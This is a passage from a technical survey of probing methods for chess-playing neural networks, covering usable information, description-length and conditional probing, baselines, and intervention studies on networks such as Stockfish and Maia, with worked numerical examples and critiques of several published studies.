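Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the limit on the probe part of the definition of information. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed probes, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

H_V(C | Z) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(c | z)

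The usable information is the improvement over the best probe in the family that ignores the activations:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate. If V contains only linear probes, a layer can have more usable information than the board, because the network's computation can put a concept into linear form. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the text usable.

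Suppose a linear probe for a pin is right 60% of the time on the input and 90% at layer 10, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the probe's confidence always matches its accuracy. The usable information is then 0.03 bits on the input and 0.53 bits at layer 10. For concepts with a range of values, the usable information for linear probes with normally distributed errors of fixed spread is r² times the variance of the concept. The unpenalised r² is therefore already a measure of usable information, as long as the researcher names the family of probes along with the score.

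The choice of probe is therefore a hypothesis about how the network stores the concept. It also affects how reliable the estimate is, since Xu and colleagues prove tighter error bounds for simpler families. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the measure and restates its definition, along with a version for single examples that is negative when the model would have predicted that example better without the input.

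### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of fitting the probe in the score. In their setup, Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Bob can use its predictions, but he needs the probe too, and a complicated probe takes more bits to describe.

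One version of the measure, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(cᵢ | zᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after fitting. The KL term measures, in bits, how far β has moved from α, and weights that need little precision add few bits to it.

The other version, the online code, charges for the examples that the probe needs. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible answers. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on:

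L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where θᵢ stands for the weights fitted to the first i blocks. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step.

In an invented example, two probes for a pin are each trained on 100,000 positions, and both reach a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits per position. On a trained layer, the probe reaches this level after 100 labels. Encoding those labels takes 1 bit each, so encoding all the labels takes 100 + 99,900 × 0.2 bits, or about 20,000. On an untrained layer, encoding takes 1 bit per label for the first 25,000 positions, 0.6 bits for the next 25,000 and 0.2 bits for the rest, which adds up to 50,000 bits. The final accuracy would be the same, but the description length is greater for the second probe because it needs more labels to get there.

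Voita and Titov found such differences in the language model ELMo. On its word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers did better on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times and description length never did. In a separate experiment, they compared trained layers with random ones on top of the same trained word vectors:

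| Activations | Accuracy on parts of speech | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors alone | 91.3% | 462 |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294 |
| First layer, trained | 97.8% | 192 |

Training raises accuracy by only 2.1 points over random weights but shortens the code by 35%. The trained layer saves 270 kilobits over the word vectors, of which the random layer already saves 168. Description length therefore shows the effect of training more clearly than accuracy does, but researchers still need the untrained network for comparison. The method is still current in language research, where *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes both codes.

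### Conditional probing for material and pins

*Conditional probing*, which gives the probe the activations together with a baseline B, measures the gain in usable information:

I_V(Z → C | B) = H_V(C | B) − H_V(C | B, Z)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed the method, used it on ELMo's two layers. When they subtracted the input's score from each layer's score, the first layer had a gain of 0.20 bits about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. When they included the input in both probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss from the first layer to the second was therefore information that the input already provided.

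For material, let B be AlphaZero's board encoding and V all linear probes without a penalty. The encoding alone gives an r² of 1, so the gain is zero at every layer, however the network uses material. With the AlphaZero study's L1 penalty, the encoding alone gave an r² of only 0.01 for the material difference in the earlier calculation, at the lightest penalty. If a layer has one activation equal to a tenth of the difference, the combined probe can use it to score almost 1. The gain of 0.99 would come entirely from the penalty.

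The earlier variant with two black knights shows what the method adds for a pin. Let r be 1 if White's rook is on e1 and 0 if it is on d1, and let k be 1 if Black's king is on e8 and 0 if it is on d8. All four positions are equally likely, and a knight is pinned when r = k. Suppose the layer has a single activation, h = ReLU(r + k − 1), which is 1 only when both pieces are on the e-file.

| Linear probe receives | Best accuracy | Usable information |
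|---|---|---|
| r and k | 75% | 0 bits |
| h | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| r, k and h | 100% | 1 bit |

A linear probe on r and k alone can classify three of the four positions correctly, but no choice of weights gives it a lower cross-entropy than guessing. The combined probe can compute the pin exactly as 1 − r − k + 2h. The layer no longer shows the rook and king separately, but it supplies h, which a linear probe on the board cannot compute. Subtracting the input's score from the layer's gives a gain of 0.31 bits, while conditional probing gives the full 1 bit.

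A unit like h can also arise by chance in a network with random weights. To measure what training added, a researcher should therefore compute the conditional gain for an untrained copy too. The combined probe needs more data as well. An AlphaZero layer and the input together have 24,000 numbers, so the probe has an even chance of fitting random labels on about 48,000 positions, just below the size of the smallest training set in the AlphaZero study.

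No study of a game-playing network appears to have reported description length, usable information or conditional probing under those names. McGrath and colleagues suggest description length as an improvement, and Lovering and colleagues cite it in their study of Hex but report selectivity instead. The closest match is Chung and colleagues' Sokoban study, which gave its predictor the board with and without the agent's internal state. The online code would be the easiest of these measures to add to an existing study, since it uses an ordinary probe and the same labelled positions. With Voita and Titov's block sizes, the probe must be fitted ten times for each concept and layer.

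## What a gain over the baselines shows about learning and about use

Suppose a probe for one concept scores 0.90 on the board encoding and 0.95 on a layer of the trained network, while a probe for a second concept scores 0.60 and 0.65. Both gains are 0.05, or 50 more right answers in 1,000 test positions. But errors fall from 100 to 50 for the first concept, a 50% reduction, and from 400 to 350 for the second, a 12.5% reduction.

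A gain over the baselines can look larger or smaller depending on how the researcher reports it. Even a large gain doesn't show whether the network uses the concept when it plays.

### Stating a gain

These percentages are Garg's share of the possible improvement, which is (s − b) / (1 − b) for a network score s, a baseline b and a best possible score of 1. Unlike the plain difference, the share doesn't depend on the scale. On the scale that McGrath and colleagues use, 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.80 and 0.90, so the difference doubles to 0.10 but the share is still 50%. The gain in usable information also differs between the two examples. If a probe's confidence matches its accuracy and guessing is right half the time, the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.18 bits and the rise from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.04.

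The share becomes misleading when the baseline is nearly perfect. Going from 0.998 to 0.999 also removes half the errors, but that is one position in 1,000, and a single wrong label could account for it. For material, the input baseline can reach 1, and the formula then divides by zero. Researchers should report both raw scores along with whichever measure they prefer.

A gain also needs an interval. The table assumes that the researcher tests each probe on its own random sample of 1,000 positions.

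| Baseline | Network | Difference (95% interval) | Share of errors removed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 50% (31% to 64%) |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 12.5% (2% to 22%) |

Testing both probes on the same positions usually narrows these intervals, because only the positions on which the probes disagree affect the difference.

The intervals cover variation from the choice of test sample but not from the untrained network's random weights. If three untrained networks score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, a researcher who tries only one could report a gain of 0.07 (a share of 58%), 0.05 (50%) or 0.03 (38%) for the same trained network.

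### Present, learned and used

A concept is present in a layer if a probe can read it there. The network has learned the concept, in the sense used here, if a probe can read it more easily from the trained network than from an untrained copy. The network uses the concept if changing the information about it inside the network would change the output.

A toy network shows how a concept can be present and learned without being used. Suppose that a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and that the network computes its evaluation as

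evaluation = 3z₁ + 0z₂

If training has made z₂ equal to 1 exactly when a piece is pinned, a probe on this layer detects pins perfectly and can beat every baseline. But z₂ has a weight of zero, so changing it does not affect the evaluation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a related case in Leela, where later layers discard some correct puzzle solutions that earlier layers had found.

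Conversely, a network can rely on material in every evaluation even though a linear probe for it does no better on the network's activations than on the raw board input. To test whether a network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the training data, the activations or the weights and then observe what the network does.

### Stockfish networks that never saw a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson trained the evaluation network of Stockfish 15.1 on positions generated by Leela Chess Zero, once on the full data and once for each of six concepts, leaving out every position in which that concept held. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the version trained on the full data, 3,000 at each of the search depths 14, 15 and 16. They measured a concept's importance by the loss in playing strength, in Elo rating points.

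| Withheld concept | Win rate against the regular version | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

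The order mostly agrees with chess teaching, in which the bishop pair is worth more than the knight pair. The loss for the five pawns, which should be irrelevant, is within the margin of error.

Pálsson and Björnsson also checked whether withholding positions had changed the evaluation as expected. They fitted a weighted sum of piece-count differences to each network's output and compared the weights. The network trained without lone-queen positions valued the queen at about half a pawn less. The one trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, but the one trained without knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. Withholding rook-pair positions barely changed the value of the second rook.

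They then probed the second layer of the regular network, the restricted networks and an untrained one, using a million positions from games on the website Lichess. For each kind of probe, they calculated how well three quantities correlated with the Elo losses. They also fitted a line to five concepts and used it to predict the Elo loss of the sixth, leaving out each concept in turn. The table gives the correlations, with the average prediction error in Elo points in brackets.

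| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Minus the untrained network | Minus the network that never saw the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 (9.61) | 0.64 (10.48) | 0.83 (5.68) |
| Decision trees | 0.68 (9.77) | 0.67 (10.15) | 0.87 (5.83) |
| Neural network | 0.73 (8.84) | 0.72 (8.90) | 0.92 (3.68) |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the untrained baseline was not helpful in their domain. When retraining is possible, they recommend comparing the regular network with one trained without exposure to the concept.

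The prediction errors also need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Predicting each Elo loss as the average of the other five, without using the probes, gives an average error of 10.2 points. Raw probe accuracy improves on this by less than 1.4 points at best, so it is a very weak predictor of importance. Comparison with the restricted networks, using the neural probe, cuts the error by almost two thirds.

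Six concepts are too few to rank the methods with confidence. If they were a random sample of chess concepts, the usual approximation would give 95% intervals of −0.20 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73 and 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The difference between 0.73 and 0.72 is too small to interpret with this sample size. The results from all three probes favour the restricted networks, but the probes were tested on the same concepts and networks, so their results are not independent.

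Testing more concepts would not solve another problem with the verdict on the untrained baseline. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the correlation with importance unchanged. Suppose three concepts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 on the trained network. If the untrained network scores 0.60 on all three, training has added a great deal. If it scores 0.84 on all three, training has added much less, especially for the last concept. The correlation is the same in both cases, so a baseline can completely change what one should conclude about learning while hardly changing the correlation. Comparison with the untrained network measures how much training added, while Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether that gain predicts importance.

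The restricted networks have an advantage in this test because the Elo losses are also measured on them. If one training run went badly, its network's probe accuracy and playing strength could both fall, which would increase both differences. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, and its probe error bars come from splitting the probing data five ways. The number of positions removed also varies by concept. Training a network with the same number of random positions removed would show how much of each loss comes from having less data.

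Elo loss is only one measure of how much a network uses a concept. It depends on how often the concept decides games as well as on how strongly the network responds when the concept occurs. A network could evaluate endings with opposite-coloured bishops quite differently from other bishop endings and still lose few Elo points if that knowledge were removed, because such endings are uncommon.

Two findings do not depend on the correlations. Probe accuracy was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, though losing the bishop pair meant losing twice as many points. Both concepts compare counts of one piece type, so it makes sense that they are about equally easy to read. For the four less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network trained without examples of the concept as on the regular one. A probe can evidently detect a knight-pair advantage even if the network's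 training included no examples of it.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, also compared probe gains with importance. It estimated importance by Shapley values, which measure how much each concept improves a prediction of the network's evaluation, averaged over all combinations of the other concepts. "Winnable", whose probe score rose more than fourfold after the first layer, ranked second with 0.187. "Space", whose score hardly rose, had only 0.002. The paper calls "Space" the least important concept, although its own figures for the pawn, knight and queen terms are lower. Shapley values of this kind also measure how well a concept predicts the output, so they can be high for a concept that the network doesn't use but that correlates with something it does use.

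### A readable pin and a move that stays the same

The pin study, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, goes a step further by changing the activations of a trained network. As its probe clearly beat the input, the untrained network and the random labels, the pin is present and training made it easier to read. To test use, the study applied mean-difference patching. It takes the average activations for positions with a pin, subtracts the average for positions without one, and adds a multiple of the resulting direction d to the activations of a new position:

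z′ = z + αd

Here α sets the size of the change. Patching changed the value the network predicted for the position, which by itself looks like good evidence that the network uses pins.

Two controls weakened that interpretation. One was a placebo direction for a broader concept, a king on the same line as a long-range piece. Changes along this direction affected the output more than changes of the same size along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a change along the placebo direction could alter the output strongly while barely changing the reading along the pin direction.

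A random direction would have been a much weaker control. The network has 1,024 activations per token, and a random direction in that many dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, with any particular direction that affects the output. Almost any direction that training has shaped should therefore affect the output more than a random one.

The other control was the recommended move, which rarely changed. The network predicts values in narrow ranges, called buckets, and the predicted bucket changed far more often than the move did. If each bucket is 0.01 wide and patching lowers the value of every move by 0.03, all the predicted buckets change but the ranking of the moves stays the same.

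The probe and the patching also worked best at different layers, in both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version. A researcher who patched only the layer with the highest probe score would have missed the layer where patching had the most effect.

These results do not prove that the network ignores pins. In the opening example, with the rook on e1 and the knight on e5, White should capture the undefended knight whether Black's king is on e8 or f8, so removing the pin should not change the move. If Black's pawn is on f6 instead of f7, it defends the knight, and the pin matters. White can then attack the knight with f2–f4, and the knight can escape only if the king is on f8. Pairs of positions like these would test whether the network uses the pin better than a random sample would, because in each pair the pin decides which move is best.

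Interventions are also more informative when the correct result is known. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar) uses linear probes to edit a chess-playing language model's internal representation of the board. 88% of the edits succeeded, judged by the probability the model then gave to legal moves. If an edit removes a bishop and the model stops proposing moves for it, the model must be using something very close to what the probe reads.

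Removing a component can mislead in the same way as patching. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* investigated one attention head in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. The head looked like a fork detector because disabling it lowered the raw score for moves that fork two pieces with a knight by an average of 2.78 over 100 examples. Disabling any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14.

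But for 250 forks by a pawn, the change was only +0.10. Among knight moves that did not fork anything, the effect depended on whether the move was good and whether it created a threat:

| Knight move | Average change in raw score without the head |
|---|---|
| Good, with a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, without a threat | −0.30 |
| Bad, with a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, without a threat | +0.78 |

A positive change means that the head was suppressing the move. The head supports good knight moves and suppresses bad ones, most strongly those without any purpose. Forks are very good knight moves, so the head supports them too. The first experiment correctly showed that the network uses the head for forks, but the comparison with other moves was needed to find out what the head does. The experiments used the smallest version of Maia-3, with 5 million parameters, at one skill setting, so larger versions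 may distribute these functions differently among their heads.

### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that human concepts are readable in the early layers of the 270-million-parameter network used in the pin study and fade in the deeper ones. They took six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions sorted by theme. Linear probes were right 70% to 85% of the time in layers 2 to 5 but only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. The paper concludes that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning.

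It reports no input baseline, untrained network or control task. The input baseline could change the conclusion most, because the network receives the position as text followed by a token for a move, and the linear probes read the activations at that last token. A diagram in the published version by Lomasov and colleagues labels the input "Board + Best Move".

One of the six concepts is the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawn. In a collection of exercises, the theme usually describes the best move. If the network chooses b4–b5 in such a position, the move token alone largely reveals the label. In the first layers, the activations at that token still consist largely of the move's vector, which a linear probe can read. Later layers combine the move and the board into an estimate of how good the move is, and the move itself no longer has to remain readable. Scores would then fall with depth even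 if the network had never represented the human concept.

A probe that receives only the chosen move would test this explanation. If it scored 80%, the early layers would show almost no gain over it. Probing an untrained copy of the network would help explain the decline in later layers, since random blocks can also make information harder to read in deeper layers. If the untrained copy's scores fell just as far, the decline would be no evidence about what training does to human concepts.

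The small data set also means that a probe may fail to find a signal that is still there. By Cover's count, a linear probe on 1,024 activations has an even chance of fitting random labels on 2,050 positions, which is more than the whole suite contains. Cross-validation prevents such overfitting from inflating the scores, but it doesn't make up for the lack of examples. The paper's neural probe shows how much the fitting matters. It receives all 79 tokens and could match the logistic probe by ignoring all but the last one, yet it averaged 62% accuracy on ordinary chess positions, against 77% for the logistic probe. The lower score must come from the fitting or the penalty, because the neural probe's input contains at least as much information.

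Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces on the back rank. For knight outposts, the logistic probe's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 67.9%. They take such drops as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning principles. But a probe trained on one kind of position often does worse on another, whatever its input. If a probe on the raw board lost just as much accuracy, the drop would reflect the change of positions and the probe's own shortcuts. Each concept has only 40 Chess960 examples, so a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

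Fading would not show that the network had stopped using a concept, either. Suppose a middle layer contains a separate activation for a knight outpost, and a later layer adds 0.04 to the evaluation whenever it is active. After the addition, an evaluation of 0.60 could come from an outpost, an extra pawn or a safer king. A probe could no longer distinguish these causes, even though the outpost affected the result.

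### Why concepts stay readable at every skill setting

The Maia-2 study, *Playing Dumb*, reports scores that stay flat instead of falling. Maia-2 has 11 skill settings, for player ratings from below 1100 to at least 2000. The study uses positions where the network blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones, to test whether the low settings remove knowledge of chess concepts or only change how the network acts on it.

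Linear probes for the 172 concepts averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. Yes and no answers were equally common. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across skill settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at one setting averaged at least 95.4% accuracy at the others. The paper concludes that the network keeps the concepts at every skill setting.

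As a comparison between skill settings, this is well controlled. The positions, labels and weights stay the same, so subtracting an input baseline b would not alter the difference between two settings:

(s₁ − b) − (s₂ − b) = s₁ − s₂

The probe results come without an input baseline, an untrained network or a control task, however, and these could change what the 96% means.

Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern a threat on a particular square. For example, one is true if the opponent has a piece on e5 that the mover attacks more often than the opponent defends it. Every "yes" therefore has an opposing piece on e5, while in most "no" positions that square is empty or holds one of the mover's own pieces. A probe on the board encoding can check for an opposing piece by adding six input numbers. If a share q of the "no" positions have an opposing piece there, this shortcut has an accuracy of

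(1 + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1 − q/2

With 12 opposing pieces on 64 squares, q averages about 0.19, which gives an accuracy of 91% without counting attackers or defenders. The same shortcut works for threats against the mover's own pieces. If the 128 threat concepts score 96% on the network, like the average of all 172, the gain over this baseline is about 5 points, or a little over half of the baseline's errors. A low skill setting could then erase everything the network had added beyond the shortcut and lower the probes' accuracy by only those 5 points. The variation of 0.57 points is still small compared with 5 points, but not as small as it is compared with the 46 points between guessing and 96%.

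The architecture also makes flat scores more likely. A convolutional encoder processes the board without any information about skill. The skill setting enters afterwards, through the attention in the transformer blocks, and each block adds its result to the encoder's output instead of replacing it. Much of what the probes read could therefore be identical at all 11 settings. A probe on the encoder's output would measure this directly. If it already reached 95%, the flat scores would mostly reflect information computed before the skill setting enters, although later blocks could still have made that information harder to read.

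The study's interventions give better evidence about use. The researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into move choices, separately for each of 71 concepts. They also amplified internal features associated with a concept, with randomly chosen features as a control. The table shows how often the network found the best move at settings below 1200.

| Intervention | Best-move accuracy |
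|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% |
| Amplify features associated with the concept | 42.7% |
| Retrain the final layer on the highest skill setting only | 80.0% |
| Retrain the final layer on all settings | 82.8% |

Random features barely helped, so the improvement from the concept's features did not come simply from disturbing the network. This control serves the same purpose for the intervention as a baseline does for a probe. Using features for a related but different concept, like the placebo in the pin study, would be a stricter test.

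The retrained final layer is harder to interpret because it is a linear probe whose label is the best move. As with any other probe, we need to ask how much it could have learned from the board encoding or from the activations of an untrained copy. The researchers had selected positions in which the best move responds to the concept, for instance by defending a threatened piece, which may make the move easier to predict. At all but the lowest settings, final layers retrained for one concept did worse than the original layer on positions for other concepts, so each may have learned a narrow rule for its own kind of position.

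Training on the highest setting alone still reached 80.0% at the lowest settings, which is good evidence that the activations at low and high settings are alike. This result doesn't show that the original network selects moves in this way. As the paper points out, all skill settings share the original final layer, and the skill setting acts earlier, inside the transformer blocks.
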